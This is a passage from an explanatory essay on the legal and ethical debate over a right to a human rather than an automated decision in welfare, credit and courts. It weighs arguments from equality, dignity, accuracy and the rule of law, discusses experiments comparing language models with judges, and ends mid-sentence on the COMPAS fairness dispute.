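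A formal right to a human decision does not supply the time, knowledge or lawyer needed to use it, which weakens the argument that it would give everyone what the rich already have. An opt-out could even widen the gap between the rich and everyone else. If the best-informed people leave the automated system, those who remain will have less influence over how it works, and the agency will face less pressure to improve it. A right to have a person review the software's decision also would not help a family on public insurance stay out of the data.

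A ban on automated decisions avoids unequal use because nobody has to invoke it. An agency could also avoid it by automatically sending every refusal to a reviewer, but it would then pay to review even the refusals nobody objected to. Under cheaper versions of the right, who gets a review tends to depend more on who asks.

Lévesque applies the idea only to harmful systems and accepts that other uses of AI may reduce social divisions. Automatic record clearance seems to be one such use. Someone with a good lawyer could already get a record cleared, so automation most helps people who could not or did not apply.

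### Fixing cases and fixing the system

Unequal use also affects which mistakes an agency corrects. Huq worries that fixing single cases delays repair of the whole system, partly because staff who hear appeals are not available to test the software. The agency may also lose its most effective critics if the people best able to complain get their own cases fixed, while everyone else continues to receive wrong decisions. An agency that profits from its errors may prefer to correct only the cases of those who complain, and Huq notes that some agencies have financial reasons to leave bad records uncorrected.

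People often discover that a system is faulty through individual complaints. Suppose software decides a million cases and makes the same mistake in 100 of them, all involving an unusual type of pension. An auditor who checks 1,000 cases at random has about a 90% chance of missing all 100. If one in ten of the people affected complains, the agency will receive ten complaints about the same problem.

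Complaints miss other mistakes because people seldom report receiving money they should not have, and they cannot object to decisions they never learn of. A random audit can find both kinds of mistake if they are common enough. Huq accepts a role for both complaints and audits, so he and his critics differ mainly over how to divide the budget between the two.

How much complaints help also depends on what the agency does with them. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt, for example, did little for anyone except the people who had appealed. An agency could instead record why each appeal succeeded, then find and correct similar cases, including those where nobody complained.

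## Can an automated decision respect a person's dignity better than a human one?

Some people object even to correct automated decisions because they think a machine that judges a person treats her as an object. On this view, people have a worth that things lack, so anyone making an important decision about a person must treat her as someone who has reasons for what she does and can answer for herself, which software cannot do. JURIST's *Can Algorithms Respect Human Dignity?*, a commentary on risk scores in criminal courts, argues that the state may not reduce people to "mere objects of administrative calculation". Huq cites a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues that takes its title from a blunter version of the complaint, "It's reducing a human being to a percentage".

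Dignity has influenced European law on automated decisions for decades, and *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) examines its role in data protection rules. Celeste and De Gregorio accept that automated systems can in principle be more accurate, faster and fairer than people, but point out that EU data protection law still restricts them. This restriction would be hard to explain if performance were all that mattered.

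Huq replies that supporters of the argument from dignity assume, but have not shown, that human decision-makers treat people with more respect than machines do. He thinks the opposite may be true in many offices and courts.

### What a hearing can do to a person

Huq has in mind welfare offices and criminal courts that handle large numbers of cases quickly. An official there may assess a claimant in a few minutes and rank her against everyone else. He may also dislike her. Discrimination law forbids him to decide on some grounds, such as her race, but it doesn't protect her if he simply finds her irritating. A program that uses only her earnings and diagnosis avoids this problem, but if its data include a caseworker's notes calling her uncooperative, its decision can reflect that caseworker's dislike.

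A human decision also exposes her, because a powerful stranger hears about her failings and judges them, and other people may hear about them too. Huq suggests that people's sense of their own standing may often be safer when no human is looking. Many shoppers take embarrassing purchases to the self-checkout for the same reason.

If the official has any discretion, an applicant also has to win him over, which may mean seeming grateful or hiding her anger. Automation can remove the need to ask. When Michigan began clearing old convictions automatically, many people no longer had to persuade anyone that they deserved a second chance.

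Coglianese adds in The Regulatory Review that overloaded human bureaucracies often treat people coldly and that some keep them waiting years for a decision. He thinks much of the public might prefer automated government, as many customers already prefer automated businesses. One of his examples is eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return to eBay than customers who never had a dispute.

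We can learn little about welfare from eBay, whose customers can shop elsewhere and are arguing about a purchase, not about whether they are too ill to work. Huq says only that dignity may favor machines "under plausible empirical assumptions", and he offers no direct evidence, such as studies of how claimants feel after each kind of decision. But he only needs to show that defenders of the right cannot assume people are kinder than machines.

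### Equal treatment and its price

The argument from equality is less speculative, because the inconsistency of human officials is well documented (see "How biased and inconsistent are human decision-makers?"). In *The Law of AI for Good*, Lobel argues for a right to an automated decision where automation gives better, safer and fairer results. The right would come with a duty to automate, and the law would sometimes forbid people to intervene because they would reintroduce error and bias.

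Lobel thinks American discrimination law arguably already requires employers to use software if it can now detect and remove discriminatory barriers better than a manager can. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court said that Congress had required employers to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" that discriminate by race or on similar grounds.

The argument about differences between judges is mainly about fairness, but it bears on dignity too. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Huq cites, connects dignity with rejecting certain kinds of social ranking. Huq doubts that this meaning has much to do with algorithms, but it fits the experience of a claimant who learns that another judge in the same office would have believed her. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese 2021) cites a study of the 15 most active judges in one Social Security office,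 whose grant rates ranged from below 10% to above 90%. An agency that lets so much depend on the judge can hardly say that it takes every claimant equally seriously.

Solove and Matsumi reply that consistency can make bias worse, since a biased program affects everyone it assesses. Software can also create new disfavored groups, such as people of a certain height or eye color, even after its designers remove the biases the law forbids. Solove and Matsumi conclude that inconsistent bias does less harm than consistent bias. That may be true for a group as a whole, but it doesn't help the claimant who gets the biased official.

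Equality also conflicts with the wish not to be exposed. To find out whether a program disadvantages an ethnic group or people with a certain illness, someone has to record who belongs to the group and who is ill. Lobel accepts that the right to privacy can conflict with the right to a fair decision, and would add a right to complete datasets, which she calls "data maximization". The claimant Huq describes wants nobody to look at her, but Lobel's system requires a great deal of data about her. She can have what Huq and Lobel both promise only if she objects to people knowing her secrets but not to databases holding them.

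European data protection authorities have recognized that data processing can itself harm dignity, according to *AI vs Human Dignity* (Le Moli, 2022). The authorities' examples include constant monitoring, the collection of health data from wearable devices and the publication of people's private debts.

### One claim, two procedures

Suppose a woman with Crohn's disease, a bowel illness, claims a disability benefit. She needs a toilet at short notice many times a day and sometimes doesn't reach one in time. She has told her doctor about her pain but has been too embarrassed to mention the accidents, which are the main reason she cannot hold a job.

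In one version of the procedure, an official interviews her and decides. In the other, the agency uses a system like the one Coglianese imagines. The system imports her medical records and grants the benefit if the estimated probability that she qualifies reaches a set threshold, say 60%.

| | An official decides | Software decides from records |
|---|---|---|
| What she has to do | Describe the accidents to a stranger, perhaps again on appeal | Let the agency copy her medical records |
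| What the agency learns | Mostly what she chooses to say | Her whole medical history, including a past depression |
| How it could go wrong | The official thinks she is exaggerating | The records don't mention the accidents |
| How long she waits | Probably months | Perhaps minutes once the records arrive |
| What she can do about a refusal | Tell the next official more | Get the missing facts into her records |

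With the software she avoids the interview, but because her records don't mention the accidents, it calculates her chances at 45% and refuses her the benefit. If the records had included them, the figure would have been 80%. To get the benefit, she still has to tell another person, her doctor, about the accidents.

It is easier for her to tell a doctor than an official, because she chose the doctor, who is trying to treat her and does not control her income. The automated procedure can therefore protect her dignity by moving the disclosure to someone she trusts. But it could also damage that trust, because once patients know that the agency reads everything, some will tell their doctors less and others will exaggerate.

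The agency could instead ask her about accidents on an online form, which she could fill in at home without watching anyone's face. It would still need a way to check her answers. But Le Moli notes that Britain's automated social security system may exclude people who lack digital skills, and a claimant who has to ask a neighbor for help with the form loses the privacy it was meant to give her.

Some of the humiliation of the interview comes from meeting the official, not from having a human decide. An official could read her doctor's letter and decide without meeting her, as American disability examiners already do at the first stage. She would not have to plead, and the official could not dislike her voice or her clothes. Huq's argument is therefore partly an objection to face-to-face interviews. Only software could decide without any official reading about the accidents, and it may also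 be faster and more consistent.

### Empathy from someone who does not decide

Coglianese agrees with Huq that the law should not create a right to a human decision, but he thinks automation could take away something valuable. An automated government might be smarter and fairer but still lack feeling, "even more than sterile bureaucratic processes do today". That may not matter to someone booking a campsite in a national park, but it matters more to someone who has just lost the income she lives on.

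Coglianese finds little protection for sympathetic listening in American due process law. The hearing that the Supreme Court required in *Goldberg v. Kelly* at least gave welfare recipients a chance to speak to a judge who might sympathize. The later test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* gives no weight to listening for its own sake. He expects good software to pass that test easily because it promises fewer errors at lower cost.

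Coglianese's solution is a right to human empathy. Software would make the decision, but where enough was at stake, courts could require the agency to offer a person who would listen and help. Automation might free staff to do this. He cites an estimate that US federal employees spend only 2% of their time, less than an hour a week, communicating with people outside their agencies. The US Veterans Administration already uses an algorithm to identify veterans at high risk of suicide, who need care more urgently, and people can still provide that care.

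For the woman with Crohn's disease, this could be better than either procedure in the table. A caseworker with no say over the money could explain the refusal and help her get a letter from her doctor. She would not need to impress him, and he would have no reason to suspect her. When the same official listens and decides, everything she tells him is also evidence for or against her.

Sympathy from someone who can't change anything may feel hollow, so the caseworker should at least be able to correct the person's record and have the software run again. The law also has trouble requiring empathy. A court can order an agency to provide an hour with a caseworker but can't make him care. Coglianese himself warns against overstating how much empathy people get from bureaucracies now, but an indifferent caseworker would still do less harm than an indifferent judge.

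### Who bears the weight

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, a 2026 article in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, argues that some decisions need a human even if software would always reach the same conclusion as the experts. The argument draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who wrote in 1977 about recognition respect, the kind of respect that people can claim simply because they are moral agents. It runs roughly as follows:

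1. When a decision could take away a person's liberty, health or life, whoever makes it owes her recognition respect.
2. Showing that respect means bearing the moral weight of the decision. Someone has to endorse it for this particular person, knowing what it will do to her life, and take responsibility for it even if it is correct.
3. Only a moral agent can do this, and it takes self-consciousness and a share in human vulnerability.
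4. Software has neither. If it makes the decision and a person merely reports the result, nobody has shown her the respect she is owed.

Susienka applies this mainly to people who already have duties toward the person affected, as a judge has toward a defendant and a doctor toward a patient. A patient whose insurer will not pay for life-saving treatment deserves to hear this from someone who understands what the refusal means for her. The argument is also a reply to Lobel's point about equality. If software judged every defendant, it would treat them all alike, but no judge would have recognized any of them as an equal.

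The third step partly depends on what AI can do. Susienka accepts that AI agents pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but sees no reason to expect them to become capable of self-reflection. Readers who are less sure of this can still accept much of the argument. Susienka adds that even a machine that could bear the weight would lack the relationships people have with one another, so it would still be doubtful whether people should hand the job over.

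Susienka also thinks people degrade themselves when they hand such decisions to software. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the man in front of her has a reason to ask whether the law should be so harsh. If software imposes it, fewer people will face that question. Susienka borrows a phrase from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies begin to fail when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for what their society does.

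### Worse decisions on purpose

Le Moli's essay in the *Revue européenne du droit*, subtitled "When Human Underperformance is Legally Required", reaches a similar conclusion through international law. Le Moli describes dignity as a source of other rights and a limit on what states may do in pursuit of good results. For example, a government cannot defend torture by showing that it works. Le Moli argues that good performance is likewise not enough to justify delegating a decision to software, and that the law may require a human to make the decision even if the human will do it worse.

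Dignity can override efficiency, but most of Le Moli's examples have little to do with who decides. They include cameras in changing rooms, employers who demand sensitive information and welfare systems that people without computer skills can't use. Replacing the software behind a changing-room camera with a human viewer would make the intrusion worse. None of these cases shows that respecting a person's dignity requires a human decision.

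The word "underperformance" also makes it easy to overlook the people who would suffer from it. If officials would wrongly refuse 60 of 1,000 valid claims and software would wrongly refuse 40, requiring human decisions would leave 20 more sick people without an income. Someone who shares Le Moli's view could answer that the software wrongs all 1,000 claimants by denying them proper respect, while the extra 20 suffer an honest mistake. That position is consistent, but it would be hard to explain to those 20 people, because being unable to pay the rent also harms their dignity.

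Solove and Matsumi resist the comparison for a different reason. They use the name "Awful Human Argument" for the claim that machines should decide because people decide so badly. In their view, this claim wrongly assumes that people and machines decide in the same way and differ only in how well they do it. Software needs information it can process, so it favors what an agency can count. It might record how many times the woman with Crohn's disease went to the hospital but not how she plans every trip around toilets. Solove and Matsumi also point out that emotion can help people see what matters. An official moved by her story may have understood something about her illness that the hospital visits don't show.

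The point about counting has become weaker, because a language model can read both her own account of her day and her hospital record. But the faults of either officials or machines do not show that the other is fit to judge people. Solove and Matsumi say much the same at the end of their essay, where they write that awful humans produce awful results "whether alone or combined with a machine". Someone with a right to a human decision could still be judged by an awful human.

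### The hurried, hostile official

Huq's argument for machines depends on how officials actually behave, and officials could behave better. If an agency gave claimants a private room, a patient official and a quick answer, most of his reasons for preferring software would disappear. Because his argument depends on officials' behavior, it also cannot refute Susienka's, which is about who may make the decision. If someone who had hurt a friend let a company write and send an apology he hadn't read, the friend would still not have received an apology from him, even if the company wrote a better one than he could have.

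A criminal sentence is fairly close to an apology, because a court is telling someone that he did wrong, and it matters who says so. A benefit payment is less like one, because a woman who meets the conditions is entitled to the money and may not care whether anyone felt the seriousness of approving it. A credit agency like SCHUFA has no relationship with OQ comparable to a doctor's with a patient. Since Huq leaves most trials out of his argument, he and Susienka disagree about less than they seem to. They disagree mainly over decisions such as bail, which courts make in large numbers but which can put a person in jail.

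Susienka's argument is weaker when officials are bad. The woman with Crohn's disease might get ten minutes with a man who thinks most claimants are liars, barely looks up and refuses her. If being human is enough for him to satisfy the demand for recognition, the demand has become a formality. If he fails it too, she needs an official who pays attention, and a right to a human decision does not give her one. Susienka seems to accept that he fails, since the article says a decision like this ought not to leave people cold. But it doesn't consider Huq's suggestion that officials may show people less respect than machines do, and it even lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision.

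A right to an attentive human would be expensive. If a court lengthened its bail hearings from five minutes to half an hour, it would need six times as many hours of judges' time. The law would also need a way to check that judges used the extra time to listen.

Susienka's best defense is probably that the hostile official could have done better. The claimant can blame him and demand the attention he owed her, but demanding attention from software makes no sense. This explains why his failure is a different kind of wrong from a machine's and why she might resent it more, but it does not show that she was better off with him than with a program that would have paid her promptly. The people who chose the program are also accountable for it, though none of them looked at her case.

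As a compromise, software could propose a decision and a person could adopt it. Susienka objects to officials who report a result without making it their own, but that objection does not cover an official who works through the software's reasons and comes to agree with them. A sound reason then need not lose its value because software produced it first. The Nevada referees, who would have five minutes to check each drafted ruling, could hardly work through its reasons in that time. Susienka doubts that many officials would do so, given the pressure on them to go along with the software. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) is more pessimistic, concluding that the right in Article 22 has failed in all its aims, including the protection of dignity. Adam-Prassl argues that the law should instead find ways to foster human agency, and that putting humans in the loop is not enough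 to do that.

The compromise also reduces accuracy. An official's endorsement means something only if he is free to withhold it, and officials who are free to depart from an accurate program usually make its results worse (see "Does human review remove errors or add them?"). Where the program is accurate, more people will receive wrong decisions so that everyone can have a decision that an official endorses.

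Susienka would let people have an AI judge if they wanted one, as members of a group that local courts have long mistreated might. This seems right if the dignity at stake belongs to the person affected. The woman with Crohn's disease knows better than any legislature whether she would rather face an official or a database, so her dignity is a better argument for letting her choose than for banning automated decisions. Her choice would not settle Susienka's other worry, about what happens to people who hand their hardest decisions to machines. Even if a defendant gives up the respect that a judge owes him, his fellow citizens are still responsible for whom they lock up.

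## Does the case extend to decisions that need moral or legal judgment?

Huq's argument covers only decisions with plenty of past cases to learn from and something measurable to predict. A court trying a murder or a complicated contract dispute usually has neither, so in 2020 he left most trials out.

Huq also thought machine learning was poor at questions of cause and effect. In a study of hip replacements, a model could identify patients who would live long enough to benefit from surgery, but it could not estimate how much the surgery would help each of them, which a hospital needs to know to decide who goes first. He found no suggestion in the literature that machine learning could answer ethical questions, such as who deserves priority. Researchers had trained a program to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, but Huq pointed out that predicting a judgment is different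 from making one.

The limit on causal questions gives little reason to prefer a human, because a doctor also cannot work out the effect of surgery from records of who survived without an experiment or extra assumptions. The limit on ethical questions matters more, but Huq derives it from what the technology could do, not from a principle about who should judge, so the limit moves if the technology improves. He seems to have expected this, since he wrote that machines "cannot (yet?)" resolve such questions.

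### Models that apply the law

Language models weaken the technical reason for leaving trials out. They learn from text of all kinds, so a court doesn't have to supply thousands of similar cases or choose a number to predict. Given a statute, some precedents and the facts, a model can write a ruling with reasons.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case differed in whether the file made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy did not. The judges responded to sympathy and were less bound by precedent. Law students in the earlier experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

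Posner and Saran (2025) told GPT-4o to consider sympathy and asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but it still dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant. They report this in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they edited.

Eric Posner described another experiment in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*. It concerned choice of law, which means deciding which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, while human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

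Posner doubts that this makes the models better judges, and asked his audience whether they would want law students on the bench. But resembling students counts against the models only if the judges were wise to respond to sympathy. A war crimes defendant's good character may have no bearing on whether the law supports his conviction, in which case the judges were biased in his favor. The study had only 31 judges, about eight for each of the four versions of the case, so the result may not hold for judges in general. Posner and Saran accept that whether the model judged better or worse may depend less on progress in AI than on old disagreements about what judges should do.

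Posner has a plausible explanation for the models' behavior. Judges write their opinions as if the law alone had produced the result, so a model trained on those opinions learns the legal reasons they give but not whatever else influenced the judges.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports the same rigidity on a larger scale. Its six experiments compared three models with lay people and legal professionals, covering about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the case. When the models were told to follow the law, justice had little effect on their decisions, and when they were told to decide justly, the legal rules had little effect. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may balance the two better. But if one line of instructions determines which consideration counts, whoever writes that line makes much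 of the judgment in advance.

Many legal questions depend on whether someone acted reasonably. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with people on 25 such questions and found that the models generally gave similar answers, but varied less than people did and sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Their answers also favored governments and corporations more than people's did. That should worry anyone who wants to use them in the disputes covered here, since a benefits claimant is usually arguing with the government and OQ's dispute was with a credit agency.

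A model's answers about the meaning of everyday words are about as representative as one person's. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that three models' answers differed from the average human answer by about 20 to 24 percentage points, while a typical person's differed by 21 to 23.

### What people still do

Many American federal judges already use AI, but few use it daily. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 61.6% of respondents use at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 5.4% do so daily.

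Appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the outcome of the case did not depend on the answer. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges* reports that Newsom and his fellow panelists at a discussion agreed that judges should not hand the decision itself to a model.

Posner expects the use of AI to grow in private arbitration before it does in the courts. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue only on paper. The system assesses the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues it. The system handles a dispute only if both sides agree.

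An unemployed worker in Nevada would have no such choice under the state's plan, described earlier, to have a model draft rulings on benefit appeals. A human referee would still hear the witnesses and sign the ruling.

Those appeals can involve moral judgment even though they are routine. A Nevada worker can lose her benefits if her employer fired her for misconduct. Suppose a cashier left her shift an hour early, without permission, because her child's school had called to say he was ill. Even if she and her employer agree on all the facts, the referee has to decide whether leaving was misconduct, and no amount of past data on cashiers will settle that. Huq treated welfare decisions as suitable for machines, but his limit excludes some of them as well as court decisions.

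### Why accuracy cannot settle these cases

A court eventually learns whether a released defendant came back, but no later event will show whether the cashier's early departure was misconduct. Researchers can compare a program's answer with the referees' answers, but agreement doesn't show that the program is right.

Suppose 100 referees read her file, and 60 find no misconduct while 40 find misconduct. A program that sides with the majority agrees with a randomly chosen referee 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen referees agree with each other only about 52% of the time, because both find no misconduct 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both find misconduct 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The program therefore matches the referees better than they match one another, and this would be true even if the 60 were all making the same moral mistake.

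The research on bail and lending therefore can't simply be extended to questions like this one. The argument from inconsistency still applies, since the cashier's benefits would depend on which referee she got. But as with asylum claims, nobody can show that a program would make smaller errors, because nobody has the right answers to compare its decisions with.

Accuracy stops being a usable measure only on questions where informed people who know the facts still disagree. Whether the cashier left at three o'clock or four has a right answer, even if nobody can prove it. And if 98 of the 100 referees had agreed about misconduct, most people would accept their verdict as a fair standard for testing a program.

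### Judging the opinion instead of the judge

Before language models could write a decent opinion, Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, offered a way around the missing record. His *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions in the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do.

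Volokh uses persuasion as the test because people disagree about which rulings are correct, fair or wise, but each evaluator can say whether an opinion convinced them. He then argues roughly as follows:

1. A program that can write persuasive legal arguments can write an opinion for every possible result in a case.
2. If it can also estimate which opinion would persuade most, it can recommend a result to a human judge.
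3. If judges almost never need to correct its recommendations, the law should let it decide alone, just as a law firm stops checking an associate's work once it makes her a partner.

He accepts that this would require constitutional changes and would test programs in arbitration first. He proposes a separate contest for questions of fact, using recorded testimony from cases where the organizers know who lied.

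The proposal is more attractive because it promises cheaper justice. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, cites estimates that 30 million cases are waiting in India's courts and 100 million in Brazil's. For many of the people in those cases, the alternative to a program is several more years without any decision rather than a hearing before a thoughtful judge.

A fluent opinion can be persuasive even when its reasoning is unsound. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the exam for joining Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models got 72% of the facts right on average but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. Newer models would probably do better. One examiner said of a model's work that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The examiners noticed the flaws, which gives some support to Volokh's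 faith in expert evaluators.

His evaluators may not agree with one another. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026), three people graded models' reasoning about European human rights cases. Their agreement on how comprehensive the reasoning was scored 0.09, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Three language models grading the same work scored 0.41, but their grades matched the human consensus only weakly. If human evaluators differ this much, a program could pass or fail depending on who is on the panel. Replacing them with models would make the grades more consistent, but the grades would measure something different.

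Volokh suggests that elected politicians could choose the evaluators, and acknowledges that a conservative panel might prefer a different program from a liberal one. Politicians already pick human judges partly for their views. But a president who appoints a judge fills one seat, while a panel that picks a program for every court settles a disputed question in all of them at once. Lawyers have long argued, for example, over whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or an option to perform or pay damages. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner, who works for a legal software company, argues that choosing among the language models already on sale means taking a side.

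### Does it matter how a judge follows the law?

Volokh says we should look at the results, not the method. Tasioulas disagrees, based on a modest idea of the rule of law that he takes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In this view, laws should be general, public, clear and fairly stable, and officials should apply the laws they have announced. Software might seem especially good at applying announced laws, since it does not get tired or take bribes.

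A program can produce rulings that fit a rule without using the rule to reach them. A neural network may contain nothing that corresponds to the rule. Tasioulas thinks this could matter, because we often care how a decision was made as well as what it was. People have reason to choose their own life partner, for example, even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better.

He argues that in law, officials must apply the announced rules mainly out of respect for people's ability to weigh reasons and decide for themselves how to live. He asks whether only a decision-maker with that ability can fully respect it. He thinks AI tools lack this ability because they pursue the goals people give them and can't judge whether those goals are worth pursuing. His question resembles Susienka's claim that only a moral agent can take responsibility for a decision.

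But people also need predictable courts to plan their lives. In the choice-of-law experiment, the models applied the announced rules and some of the judges did not. Someone who signed a contract relying on those rules, and then lost because a judge misread them, has little reason to feel respected. Tasioulas himself writes that a value of this kind would not necessarily settle whether to allow automated decisions. That value is one consideration to weigh against errors and delay.

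He also makes the more practical objection that lawyers who stop deciding real cases may lose the skill they need to check the programs that decide them. Volokh's contest needs experienced evaluators, and if programs took over the courts, there would eventually be no retired human judges to fill that role. Volokh expects that scholars and activists would still know enough law to evaluate the programs, but they would never have had to decide a case themselves.

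### Law that stops developing

Judges in common-law countries make law as well as apply it, usually in small steps, case by case. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, worries that software would stop this. Human judges change their minds, retire and are replaced by people who grew up with different values. A program trained on old decisions repeats them until somebody pays to retrain it, and groups that benefit from the old rules may lobby against retraining.

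Crootof doubts that human oversight would solve the problem. Designers expect a human to override the program in exceptional cases. But when society's values change, ordinary rulings become wrong, and a judge who sees the same result every day may come to think of it as natural.

She also describes an experiment in which programmers wrote software to enforce a speed limit. Programs written to follow the letter of the law issued about 498 tickets on average for a set of driving data, while those written to follow its intent issued 1.5 for the same data. Police officers and judges settle such differences gradually, whereas software applies one reading to every driver from the first day.

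Volokh would replace AI judges every three years, sooner than most human judges retire. That would answer much of the objection if a legislature required and funded the replacements, which Crootof says it would have to do. But someone also has to notice that the law needs changing, and courts often learn this from judges who disagree. After *Booker*, for instance, some judges refused to follow the sentencing ratio between crack and powder cocaine, and the Supreme Court ruled that they could. If one program had applied the ratio in every case, the Court would have had no refusals to consider.

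Inconsistent rulings are unfair to the people they affect, but they also let courts try out new readings of the law. This is a strong reason to keep human judges in appeal courts, whose rulings bind others. It has little force in an office that checks whether a claimant's savings exceed a limit, because changing the limit is the legislature's job.

### Mercy and exceptions

Human judges can also depart from a rule for the sake of the person in front of them. Huq says the hope of mercy cannot ground a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. But this argument does not cover another kind of departure, which lawyers call equity. Suppose claimants have 30 days to appeal, and a woman spends all 30 in a coma. The deadline exists to stop people from delaying, so enforcing it against her would serve no purpose. An exception for her would be justice rather than a favor, and if Tasioulas is right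 that equity is a demand of reason, she may well be entitled to it.

A legislature can allow late appeals "for good cause", but somebody must decide what counts as a good cause. A language model could easily recognize that a coma is one. Cases are harder when people disagree about whether an excuse is good enough, and these cases again raise the problem of the missing record.

Even mercy in the strict sense, leniency toward someone who deserves the full penalty, can be part of the law. Tasioulas gives the example of sentencing guidelines that treat repentance as a reason for a lighter sentence. An offender who repents has a claim to the reduction, so Huq's answer doesn't cover him either. A program could apply such a guideline, though it would have to judge whether he was really sorry.

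Volokh thinks we should want compassionate judgments rather than compassionate judges, and that his panel could select for such judgments. He is partly right, because human mercy is unreliable and often goes to people the judge happens to like. Volokh counts sympathy for a litigant's life story among the prejudices that AI judges might avoid. But a program that showed leniency to everyone with the same features would in effect create a new rule, and someone else would then fall outside it for a reason no one had foreseen. That is a reason to have something like the hardship office suggested earlier, with the power to make exceptions.

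### Which decisions stay outside

The boundary of the case against the right depends on the question a decision-maker has to answer, and one case can contain questions on both sides of it:

| Decision | Questions with an answer to check | Questions without one |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | Will he return to court? | How much risk justifies jailing him? |
| Benefits after a dismissal | When did she leave work? | Was leaving misconduct? |
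| Sentencing | Is he likely to reoffend? | How much punishment does he deserve? |
| Child custody | Which parent took the child to school? | Which home would be better for the child? |
| An appeal on a new point of law | What did earlier courts decide? | Should the rule change? |

Some moral and legal questions don't have to be decided anew in every case. A legislature can decide once how much risk justifies jail and have a program apply the threshold, provided that it accepts responsibility for the choice. Other questions, such as how much punishment a particular person deserves, are hard to settle in advance. To find out whether a type of decision depends on disputed values, an agency could run a noise audit, in which its officials judge the same cases independently. If nearly all of them agree, the agency can use their answers to test software. If they agree about the facts but reach different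 decisions, they probably disagree about values.

The argument that machines make fewer errors does not apply to those disputed questions, because nobody can measure a program's errors on them. That does not establish a right to a human decision, since it does not show that a person would decide better. Defenders of the right need a further reason, and Posner has suggested one for close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." The public can criticize a judge's values, and in many American states it can vote her out. Critics can also dispute a model's ruling, but they would have to raise objections to its values with the company that trained it or the official who bought it.

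That reason is about the public's control over the law, so it is strongest for criminal sentences and for appeals that set rules for everyone. It is much weaker when two businesses want a quick answer about a late delivery and have agreed to let a program decide.

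## What could the law guarantee instead?

Critics of a general right to a human decision still have to say what the law should offer someone wronged by an automated decision, such as a Michigan worker falsely accused of fraud by MiDAS. Some of the guarantees legal scholars have proposed would give her a claim of her own. Others would place duties on the agency and leave regulators, unions or voters to enforce them.

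### A well-calibrated machine

Huq ends his article by suggesting a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the detail to later work.

The industry's standards could be very low. If no company that sells fraud software tests it properly, an untested program meets the standard. American courts have rejected the excuse that others in the industry do the same. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few owners supplied radios then.

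Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly than Huq does, to mean only that a program's risk scores match how often the predicted outcome happens. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 200 of them would default. A program that gives every applicant a risk of 20% is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of them would default, but the lender can't use its scores to tell which ones. A second program gives 500 applicants a risk of 5% and the other 500 a risk of 35%. It is also perfectly calibrated if 25 people in the low-risk half and 175 in the high-risk half would default.

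| | Everyone gets 20% | Half get 5%, half get 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Yes | Yes |
| Chance that a defaulter scores above a non-defaulter (ties count half) | 50% | 73% |
| Mean squared error | 0.16 | 0.1375 |
| Defaults if the lender accepts scores up to 20% | 200 out of 1,000 loans | 25 out of 500 loans |

For a calibrated program, the mean squared error equals p(1 − p) minus the variance of the scores, where p is the share of all applicants who would default. Here p(1 − p) is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The first program's scores do not vary, so its error is 0.16. Each of the second program's scores is 0.15 away from the average, so the variance is 0.15², or 0.0225, and the error is 0.1375. Among calibrated programs, the one whose scores vary more has the smaller error.

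Even the second program could be unfair. If its two halves were two neighborhoods, it would be calibrated even though it used only the applicants' addresses. It would give a careful borrower in the poorer neighborhood a 35% risk because of her neighbors. A legal standard would therefore also need to cover how well a program tells people apart and whether it uses the relevant facts available about each person.

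### Why equality is hard to define

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend over the next two years, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company that sold COMPAS replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both were largely right, and a formula that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 explains how that can happen:

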